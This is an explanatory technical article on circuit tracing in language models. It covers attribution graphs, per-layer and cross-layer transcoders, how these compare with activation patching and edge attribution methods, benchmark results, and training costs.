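# Attribution graphs and circuit tracing with replacement models

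## What circuit tracing does and the ideas it builds on

Circuit tracing is a technique for working out how a language model arrived at a particular token of its output. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a special character, and language models produce text one token at a time. A researcher picks a prompt and one token of the model's response, and the technique produces an attribution graph of the intermediate steps between them. The graph's nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, concepts that became active inside the model, and candidate next tokens. Its edges show the size and sign of one node's effect on another. Circuit tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand.

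Researchers at Anthropic published the technique in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method and develops it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a short example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". The model might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence during training. The graph contains a path from units for Dallas to units for Texas, which then combine with units for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". It also contains a shortcut from Dallas to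 Austin, so both explanations are partly right. To check the two-step path, they suppressed the Texas units in the original model and switched on units for California, which they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The researchers roughly estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

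### The parts of a transformer

It is easy to trace an output back to its causes when a model only adds things up, because each term contributes a definite amount to the total. Nonlinear operations make this hard. Much of circuit tracing consists of rearranging the computation for a single prompt so that sums connect the parts researchers want to examine.

A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which is a block of ordinary artificial neurons. Both parts take the current vector as input and add their result to it. For position $t$ and layer $l$:

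$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

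Since every part only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that any two parts therefore have a direct connection, however many layers lie between them. Multiplying the earlier part's output weights with the later part's input weights gives the strength of that connection.

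The same paper takes attention heads apart. MLPs work within a single token position, and heads carry information from one position to another. A head does two separable things. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends, that is, how much weight $A_{ij}$ position $i$ gives to each earlier position $j$. Its OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from there and in what form it arrives. The output of the head at position $i$ is

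$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ depend nonlinearly on the input, but once they are known, the rest of the formula is linear in $x$. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record the attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

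Circuit tracing holds the attention patterns at the values they had on the prompt. It does the same with the scaling factors used in normalization, which rescales the vector before each part of the model takes it as input. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the heads attended to Dallas.

The MLPs still have to be dealt with. A neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest version, the ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One could also hold fixed whether each neuron is on or off, as some researchers do, but the nodes of the resulting graph would then be neurons, which are often hard to interpret.

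### Why neurons make poor units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A person would learn very little from a graph edge that runs from such a neuron to the output.

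The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Instead, each concept gets a direction in the space of neuron outputs, spread over many neurons, and these directions are only nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in very small networks trained on synthetic data. They trained a network to compress five quantities of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the quantities were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each quantity was usually zero, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. Sparsity makes this worthwhile because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere. The experiment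 shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model can predict that token with certainty but must guess among three tokens for the other kinds, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. They take this as a reason to think that changing a model's architecture will not produce neurons with one meaning each, and that researchers have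 to look for better units after training.

Recent evidence suggests that this case against neurons is somewhat overstated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' activations have already been mixed together. Using the activations themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, around 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely, about as few units as learned features needed. The paper also reproduces the Dallas result with neurons. However, the subject-verb benchmark consists of four simple sentence templates, and a small set of neurons is not necessarily easy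 to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features did substantially better than neurons on their own broader measures, which include ratings of how interpretable each unit is, though they add that graphs built from neurons would probably still be useful. Neurons therefore look like a weaker choice of unit than learned features, but using them requires no extra training.

### Sparse features, and why transcoders rather than autoencoders

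The learned features come from a second, much wider network trained on the activations of the first. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to reproduce an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each direction is a feature. The largest dictionary Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. Only a few features are active on any given token, and the inputs that activate a feature often match a concept a person can name, which is much less common for neurons.

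An SAE describes the contents of one vector, but tracing circuits mainly requires knowing how the model gets from that vector to the next. Suppose one SAE describes the input of an MLP and another describes its output. To find out how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second, one has to go through the neurons in between. If a neuron fires only when its inputs add up to more than 1.5, and two features each supply 1, neither feature makes it fire alone but both together do. The effect of each feature therefore depends on whether the other is present. A typical feature feeds into a very large number of such neurons.

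*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of experiments on a single input. Such an experiment may show that this feature matters for some later feature, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish feature is active.

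A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and differs only in its training target. It receives an MLP's input and learns to produce that MLP's output.

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $z_i$. A transcoder can therefore take the place of the MLP. With the MLP gone, no neurons stand between one feature and the next. The later feature $i'$ computes the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, the residual stream is a sum, and one of the terms in that sum is $z_i$ times the decoder vector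 of feature $i$. Within one token position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $i'$ is then

$$z_i \,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big).$$

A feature's contribution is its activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by a dot product that depends only on weights. If a feature is active at 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 2, regardless of what else happens in the model. When the effect runs through an attention head to another position, the product also includes the head's OV matrix and its fixed attention weight, and the effect remains linear.

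Each feature still has a threshold, which is nonlinear, so the linear formula holds only for the feature's preactivation, the summed input before the threshold applies. In the example of two inputs of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, a graph would show two edges of equal size running into one node. This seems a tolerable place for a nonlinearity because it is inside a labeled unit.

Transcoder features do not appear to be worse than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of a model with 410 million parameters, shuffled them, and judged each one without knowing where it came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample is small and they judged the features themselves, but in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or outperformed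 SAEs in sparsity and in fidelity to the original model.

A transcoder that replaces part of the model may produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the MLP's, and that the difference would show up only on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model.

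### The procedure in outline

1. Obtain transcoders for the model's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
2. Build the local replacement model for the chosen prompt. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs, hold attention patterns and normalization at the values they had in the original model, and add back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.
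3. Compute the graph, working backwards from the output token and recording the linear effect of each node on the nodes it feeds.
4. Prune it, discarding nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the features that remain by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role.
6. Intervene in the original model by suppressing or boosting a group of features, and see whether the effects agree with the graph.

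Without the correction in step 2, errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder in place of the MLPs, its most likely next token agreed with the original's on 50% of their test prompts, which excluded prompts the original model got wrong or found easy. With the errors added back and attention held fixed, the activations and outputs match exactly. But the errors are specific to one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model behaves like the original only on the given input, so each new prompt needs a new graph.

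The transcoders from step 1 are reusable, and training them takes most of the compute. The later steps don't require cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* follows the same procedure with an ordinary transcoder on each MLP, and Ameisen and colleagues expect useful results even from raw neurons. They still judge cross-layer transcoders to be worth training because the resulting circuits are simpler and easier to interpret.

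## Deciding when to use circuit tracing rather than patching

Older methods can locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour without transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train. Most of these methods build on activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites one value inside the model with the value it takes on a different prompt and checks whether the output changes. Patching usually shows which parts matter for a task, and an attribution graph helps show what those parts represent.

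### Activation patching and its faster approximations

Take a model that continues "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". To find out whether a particular attention head carries the difference, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the head's output each time.
2. Run it on "The teacher" again, overwrite the head's output with the value from "The teachers", and let the later layers compute as usual.
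3. Measure how far the output has moved from "is" towards "are".

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of such a swap, the indirect effect, as

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $a$ is the internal value, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value it takes on the other prompt. The "do" means that the researcher sets $a$ to $a_{\text{patch}}$. The output is scored by $m$, such as $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$.

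Patching results depend heavily on the second prompt. Suppose a researcher patches between the Dallas prompt and the parallel one about Oakland. Parts of the model that track the U.S. state have different values on the two prompts, so patching them can move the answer from Austin towards Sacramento. Parts that respond to the word "capital" have nearly the same value on both, so patching them changes almost nothing, although the answer depends on them too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the output score or the way of altering the prompt can also lead to different conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some alterations push the model into internal states it does not normally reach.

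Patching is slow because every component needs its own run on every prompt. Testing 100 components on 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 runs. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important connections with ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. It patches one connection at a time and drops it if the output barely changes. What remains is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. ACDC saves the researcher's time but still needs a run for every connection it tests.

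Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient. It takes the slope of the output score with respect to each internal value on the clean prompt and multiplies it by the difference between the two prompts:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass estimate every component's effect at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. *Beyond Patching* (2026) defines the score for an edge from $u$ to $v$ as the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the gradient of the output score with respect to the input that $v$ receives from $u$.

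Attribution patching gives a wrong estimate when the slope changes between the two prompts. Suppose the output score is 0 until $a$ reaches 1 and then rises by 1 for every unit of $a$. If $a$ is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the other, patching raises the score by 2. But the slope at 0.5 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 over 80% of the interval, so the average slope is 0.8, and multiplying it by the difference of 2.5 gives the correct effect, 2. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most of a small model but too low in its earliest layers, where integrated gradients improved it.

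The version of relevance patching (RelP) that Arora and colleagues used holds attention patterns, normalization factors and part of each neuron's activation function fixed at their values on the prompt, then takes the gradient through the resulting linear model. Circuit tracing linearizes the model in much the same way. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, RelP needed one backward pass while integrated gradients needed ten, and RelP gave better circuits in almost all settings.

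A researcher can also learn the circuit by training. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every connection a mask, a number that gradient descent adjusts to either keep the connection or replace its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt. Training favours masks that preserve the model's behaviour with few connections. On four standard tasks in GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, the method found circuits that matched the full model more closely than those found by earlier methods. It also recovered the exact circuits in two models compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known.

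These methods all typically output a list of attention heads and MLP layers, with the connections between them. A researcher might learn that head 10 in layer 12 matters for verb agreement, but the head may do many unrelated things on other text. Ameisen and colleagues' main objection is that the automated methods isolate important components without addressing what those components mean.

### Circuits made of features

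Marks and colleagues kept the gradient estimates but applied them to sparse autoencoder features. They trained the autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct, 1–15% of the variance, as an error node and scored it like any other node, so the circuit shows how much of the behaviour runs through parts they could not interpret. They kept the nodes with a large estimated effect, then scored the edges between them in a similar way. For templated sentences, they averaged the scores over examples.

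To evaluate a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived, which they call faithfulness. On verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature and error nodes explained most of the performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because each error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, and removing the residual stream errors severely damaged the circuits. Arora and colleagues' much smaller neuron circuits also suggest that the 1,500 figure was too high.

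Making the circuit readable also reduced its faithfulness. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. One of the circuit's two pathways detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect clause boundaries to carry this information to the end of the clause. The circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

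Even so, the features were useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize a person's profession on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They then inspected the features in its circuit by hand and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. This edit required no labelled data that separated profession from gender, and it would be hard to make using a list of attention heads.

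Autoencoder features still affect one another through neurons, so the edges in these circuits are estimates of a nonlinear effect. Two groups avoided this problem in 2024 by using transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues built graphs for single prompts. Because the weight part of each edge is the same for every prompt, they could also estimate how strongly two features interact on average over a dataset. They used the method to reverse-engineer several circuits, including one that GPT-2 Small uses for "greater than" comparisons. Ge and colleagues also built graphs for single prompts and analyzed the weights that hold across prompts.

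The 2025 method is closest to these two, and it computes edges in essentially the same way as Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues list four differences. First, a cross-layer feature replaces the near-copies that separate transcoders would learn at each layer. Second, pruning considers a node's influence on the output along all paths through the graph. Third, transcoder graphs now include error nodes, which Marks and colleagues had used with autoencoders. Fourth, an interactive interface lets users follow paths and group features, which matters because a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

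### How the approaches differ in use

| | Patching, attribution patching, masks | Sparse feature circuits | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attention heads and MLP layers, sometimes neurons | Autoencoder features and error nodes | Transcoder features and error nodes |
| Scope | Usually a task, over many prompts | Usually a task | One prompt |
| Contrasting prompt | Usually required | Usual, but optional | Optional |
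| Cost | One run per component and prompt for exact patching, a few passes for the approximations | Training the autoencoders, then a few passes | Training the transcoders, then one backward pass per feature |
| Meaning of an edge | Estimated change in the output score if the connection carried the other prompt's signal | The same, between features | Amount that one feature adds to another's preactivation |
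| Built-in causal test | Yes for exact patching; the approximations need a check by ablation | Ablation of everything outside the circuit | None; the researcher has to intervene separately |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. Computing a graph afterward is much faster. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, it took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Compute time is therefore a weak reason to prefer patching for a model that already has public transcoders.

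A strong edge in an EAP circuit indicates that the task score would change if that connection carried the other prompt's signal, but not what the receiving component does with the signal. In an attribution graph, the edges into a feature add up to its whole preactivation, though the sum is exact only in the local replacement model. Patching is cruder, but it intervenes on the original model, so its result is already causal evidence.

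Circuit tracing doesn't need a contrasting prompt, which helps most when a researcher has no hypothesis from which to construct one, as may happen when investigating why a model gave a strange answer. Patching methods can also work from single prompts by comparing each value with zero, and Arora and colleagues found that neurons still gave compact circuits in this setting. Without a contrasting prompt, however, a graph for an addition problem includes features that merely recognize a maths problem, which Ameisen and colleagues leave out of their diagrams by hand. Patching between two addition problems would mostly cancel these features.

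### Head-to-head results

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides the broadest comparison of circuit-finding methods. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt.

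A method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is then the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that the circuit $C$ reproduces:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

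where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. One summary score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The other, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the average of $f$ itself. It rewards circuits that perform well and can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that push against the correct answer.

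EAP with integrated gradients did best overall. On the Mary and John task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the four models, against about 0.7 for random circuits. It did less well on the harder science questions, with 0.22 on Llama. Exact patching of every edge scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which is odd because the other methods approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, whereas building a circuit means removing many edges together.

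Counterfactual prompts mattered a lot. On GPT-2 Small, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it compared each activation with its value on the counterfactual prompt, and 0.29 when it compared it with an average over the dataset. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts to score circuits.

A second part of the benchmark is less encouraging for learned features. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as the answer to a question, by swapping the values at the supposed location between two runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For the answer to the easier science questions in Gemma 2 2B, choosing among the raw dimensions of the vectors succeeded 82% of the time on average across layers, compared with 70% for choosing among sparse autoencoder features. The test did not include transcoders, and finding a variable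 differs from tracing a computation, but the result is a reason not to assume that features are always the better unit.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP with integrated gradients. Another team obtained strong CMD scores partly by filtering out edges that score positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. Filtering may be sensible for describing a task, but such an edge could be important for explaining a single answer, and averaging over examples would hide it.

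Neither the benchmark's baselines nor the eight submissions included a transcoder graph, and the scoring would not suit one very well because it requires a circuit for a whole task. The results therefore help a researcher choose among patching methods but don't show how circuit tracing would compare. The closest thing to a direct test is Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with autoencoder features. They also object that Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons in attribution graphs only after setting low activations to zero, so it remains unclear how much transcoders add over ordinary neurons.

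### Matching the method to the question

Patching is the better choice for finding where in a model a well-defined behaviour happens. It suits behaviours for which a researcher can write many similar prompts, each with a matching counterfactual. A good default is EAP with integrated gradients, followed by exact patching of the few highest-scoring components, because the gradient scores are estimates.

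Patching is also preferable for studying how the model decides where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues computed a graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph did not explain how the model picked the right option, because that choice depended on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The Mary and John task probably has the same problem. When a researcher patches an attention head or its inputs, later attention patterns can change, so the measured effect includes those changes.

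Circuit tracing is useful when a researcher wants to know which intermediate concepts a model used to produce a particular output, especially an unexpected one, and has no hypothesis yet. It is most practical if transcoders for the model already exist. Without them, Arora and colleagues' neuron graphs are a reasonable substitute, although the researchers selected by hand 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 in their Dallas graph.

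Sparse feature circuits work well for changing how a model behaves across a whole task, as with the profession classifier. They need autoencoders but no transcoders, and they can cover attention outputs as well as MLPs.

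## Choosing or training the transcoders

Most nodes in an attribution graph are transcoder features, so the graph can show only the concepts and steps that those features represent. The main choice is between a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features contribute only to the MLP output of their own layer. A researcher can also use the model's own neurons, which requires no training.

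### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream vector that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}$ the MLP's real output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations at that layer as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big).$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ are the features' encoder vectors, as in an ordinary transcoder. JumpReLU sets preactivations below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5, a preactivation of 1.4 becomes 0 and one of 1.6 stays 1.6.

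The CLT then predicts the MLP output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the decoder vectors from features at layer $\ell'$ to layer $\ell$. For example, the prediction for layer 3 is $W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to3}a^1 + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to3}a^2 + W_{\text{dec}}^{3\to3}a^3$. A PLT has only the last term.

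Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, added up over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \big\rVert^2 .$$

The second penalizes active features, with $N$ features in each layer:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

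Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. Without its length in the formula, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then flattens out at 1, so a feature's penalty is about $0.1\lambda$ when the product inside the tanh is 0.1, and almost $\lambda$ whether the product is 3 or 30. The total penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features. The simpler penalty in the 2024 transcoders kept growing with the activation, so it also pushed down activations that should have been large. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty flattens out.

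A PLT can train on one layer at a time. A CLT has to train on all of them together, because reducing an error at layer 9 may require changing a feature at layer 1. A CLT also has more parameters. In the 18-layer research model, 17 layers have an MLP, so the number of decoder vectors per feature falls from 17 at the first of these layers to 1 at the last, with an average of 9.

### What the choice does to a graph

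Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". The PLT graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating another at a later layer. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features at layer 1 replaced all of them.

Such chains are common because in many models, including this one, the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer. Normalization then scales it back down, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to maintain its effect. PLTs represent each round of amplification with a new feature, while a single cross-layer feature can represent all of it with its decoder vectors for later layers.

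In the graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output, weighted by influence, had length 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to read, have fewer places where a missing feature can break them, and pass through fewer reconstruction errors. On another prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to errors, was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs. The completeness score, which covers only the direct inputs of each node, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. Compounding errors would explain why the replacement scores differ more. If a fifth of the input to every node comes from errors, about 64% of the influence survives two steps back and about 41% survives four.

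These results come from single prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found the same ranking on a set of 260 prompts. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved both scores more than any increase in the number of features did.

The disadvantage is that a CLT can leave out steps the model takes. In the PLT graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. If the original model works as the PLT graph shows, the CLT graph oversimplifies it.

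The sparsity penalty may make this worse. Suppose a model computes something at layer 1 and uses the result at layer 2. A PLT needs an active feature at each layer, and the penalty counts both. If a single CLT feature at layer 1 can predict both outputs, the penalty counts only one, and the graph will show one step where the model took two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the write-up of a one-week project, reports that common sparsity penalties can push CLTs to merge steps in this way. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that CLTs and PLTs sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. It found interesting structure, but also some differences from the circuit that earlier researchers had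 found by other methods.

A CLT is therefore a good default for finding out which concepts contributed to an answer. Claims about the number or order of the steps are worth checking against a PLT graph of the same prompt. If the two graphs disagree, only an experiment on the original model can show which is right.

### Accuracy and training cost

The 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model has a reconstruction error of about 11.5% after normalization and averages 88 active features per token. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7% and averages 235 active features. Its error is higher despite the additional features, presumably because Haiku is a much more capable model with more to represent. Haiku's features were often richer than the small model's.

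Few groups can train at that scale. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed for training runs on Gemma 2. On eight H100s, the smaller runs would take about a day for the 2B model and 20 days for the 9B model. Much of the difference arises because the 9B run has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many training tokens.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs. In the reported run, training a CLT with 65,536 features at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens of web text took 17 hours on eight H100s.

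| Model | Features | Training tokens | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 10 million | about 3 billion | 88 | 11.5% | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | 30 million | about 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate by Ameisen and colleagues) | 2 million | 1 billion | – | – | 210 |
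| Gemma 2 9B (estimate by Ameisen and colleagues) | 5 million | 3 billion | – | – | 3,844 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Draye and colleagues) | 1 million | 0.3 billion | under 100 | roughly 20–30% | 136 |

The estimates look optimistic compared with this run. Draye and colleagues used a smaller model, half as many features and less than a third of the tokens planned for Gemma 2 2B, yet they needed about two-thirds as many GPU-hours. The estimates assume that the GPUs reach half their theoretical speed, which is hard because calculation is not the only bottleneck.

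The transcoder does not fit on one GPU. The usual solution is to give each GPU a share of the features, let it compute a partial prediction of the MLP outputs, and add up the partial predictions from all the GPUs. With a CLT, each GPU does as much arithmetic as with PLTs but exchanges L times as much data, where L is the number of layers in the model. Training also requires storing the activations of every layer for every token, which took about 20 terabytes for the Llama run. Draye and colleagues cut this to about 4 by rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing them. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, about as large as the entire error of Anthropic's best CLT for the 18-layer model, so it would be worth checking how much it affects the features.

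They also saved computation by skipping inactive features. A standard implementation multiplies every feature by its decoder vectors, even though the great majority of features are zero. With 32 features for each dimension of the model's vectors, looking up only the active features' decoder vectors was faster once fewer than about 100 features were active, which happened a third of the way through training in the Llama run. Ameisen and colleagues did not do this but think it could reduce the arithmetic of a CLT by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Even without it, they found that CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others for the same amount of training computation, because a CLT needs far fewer features in total.

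Neither loss directly rewards a good graph. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score itself, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### How training choices change the features

A larger dictionary reduces the error and makes individual features easier to interpret, but it makes them narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. A graph from a large CLT may therefore show several nodes for what a person would call one concept, and a graph of a similar prompt may show different nodes for it. A small CLT has broader features but leaves more of the computation in the error nodes.

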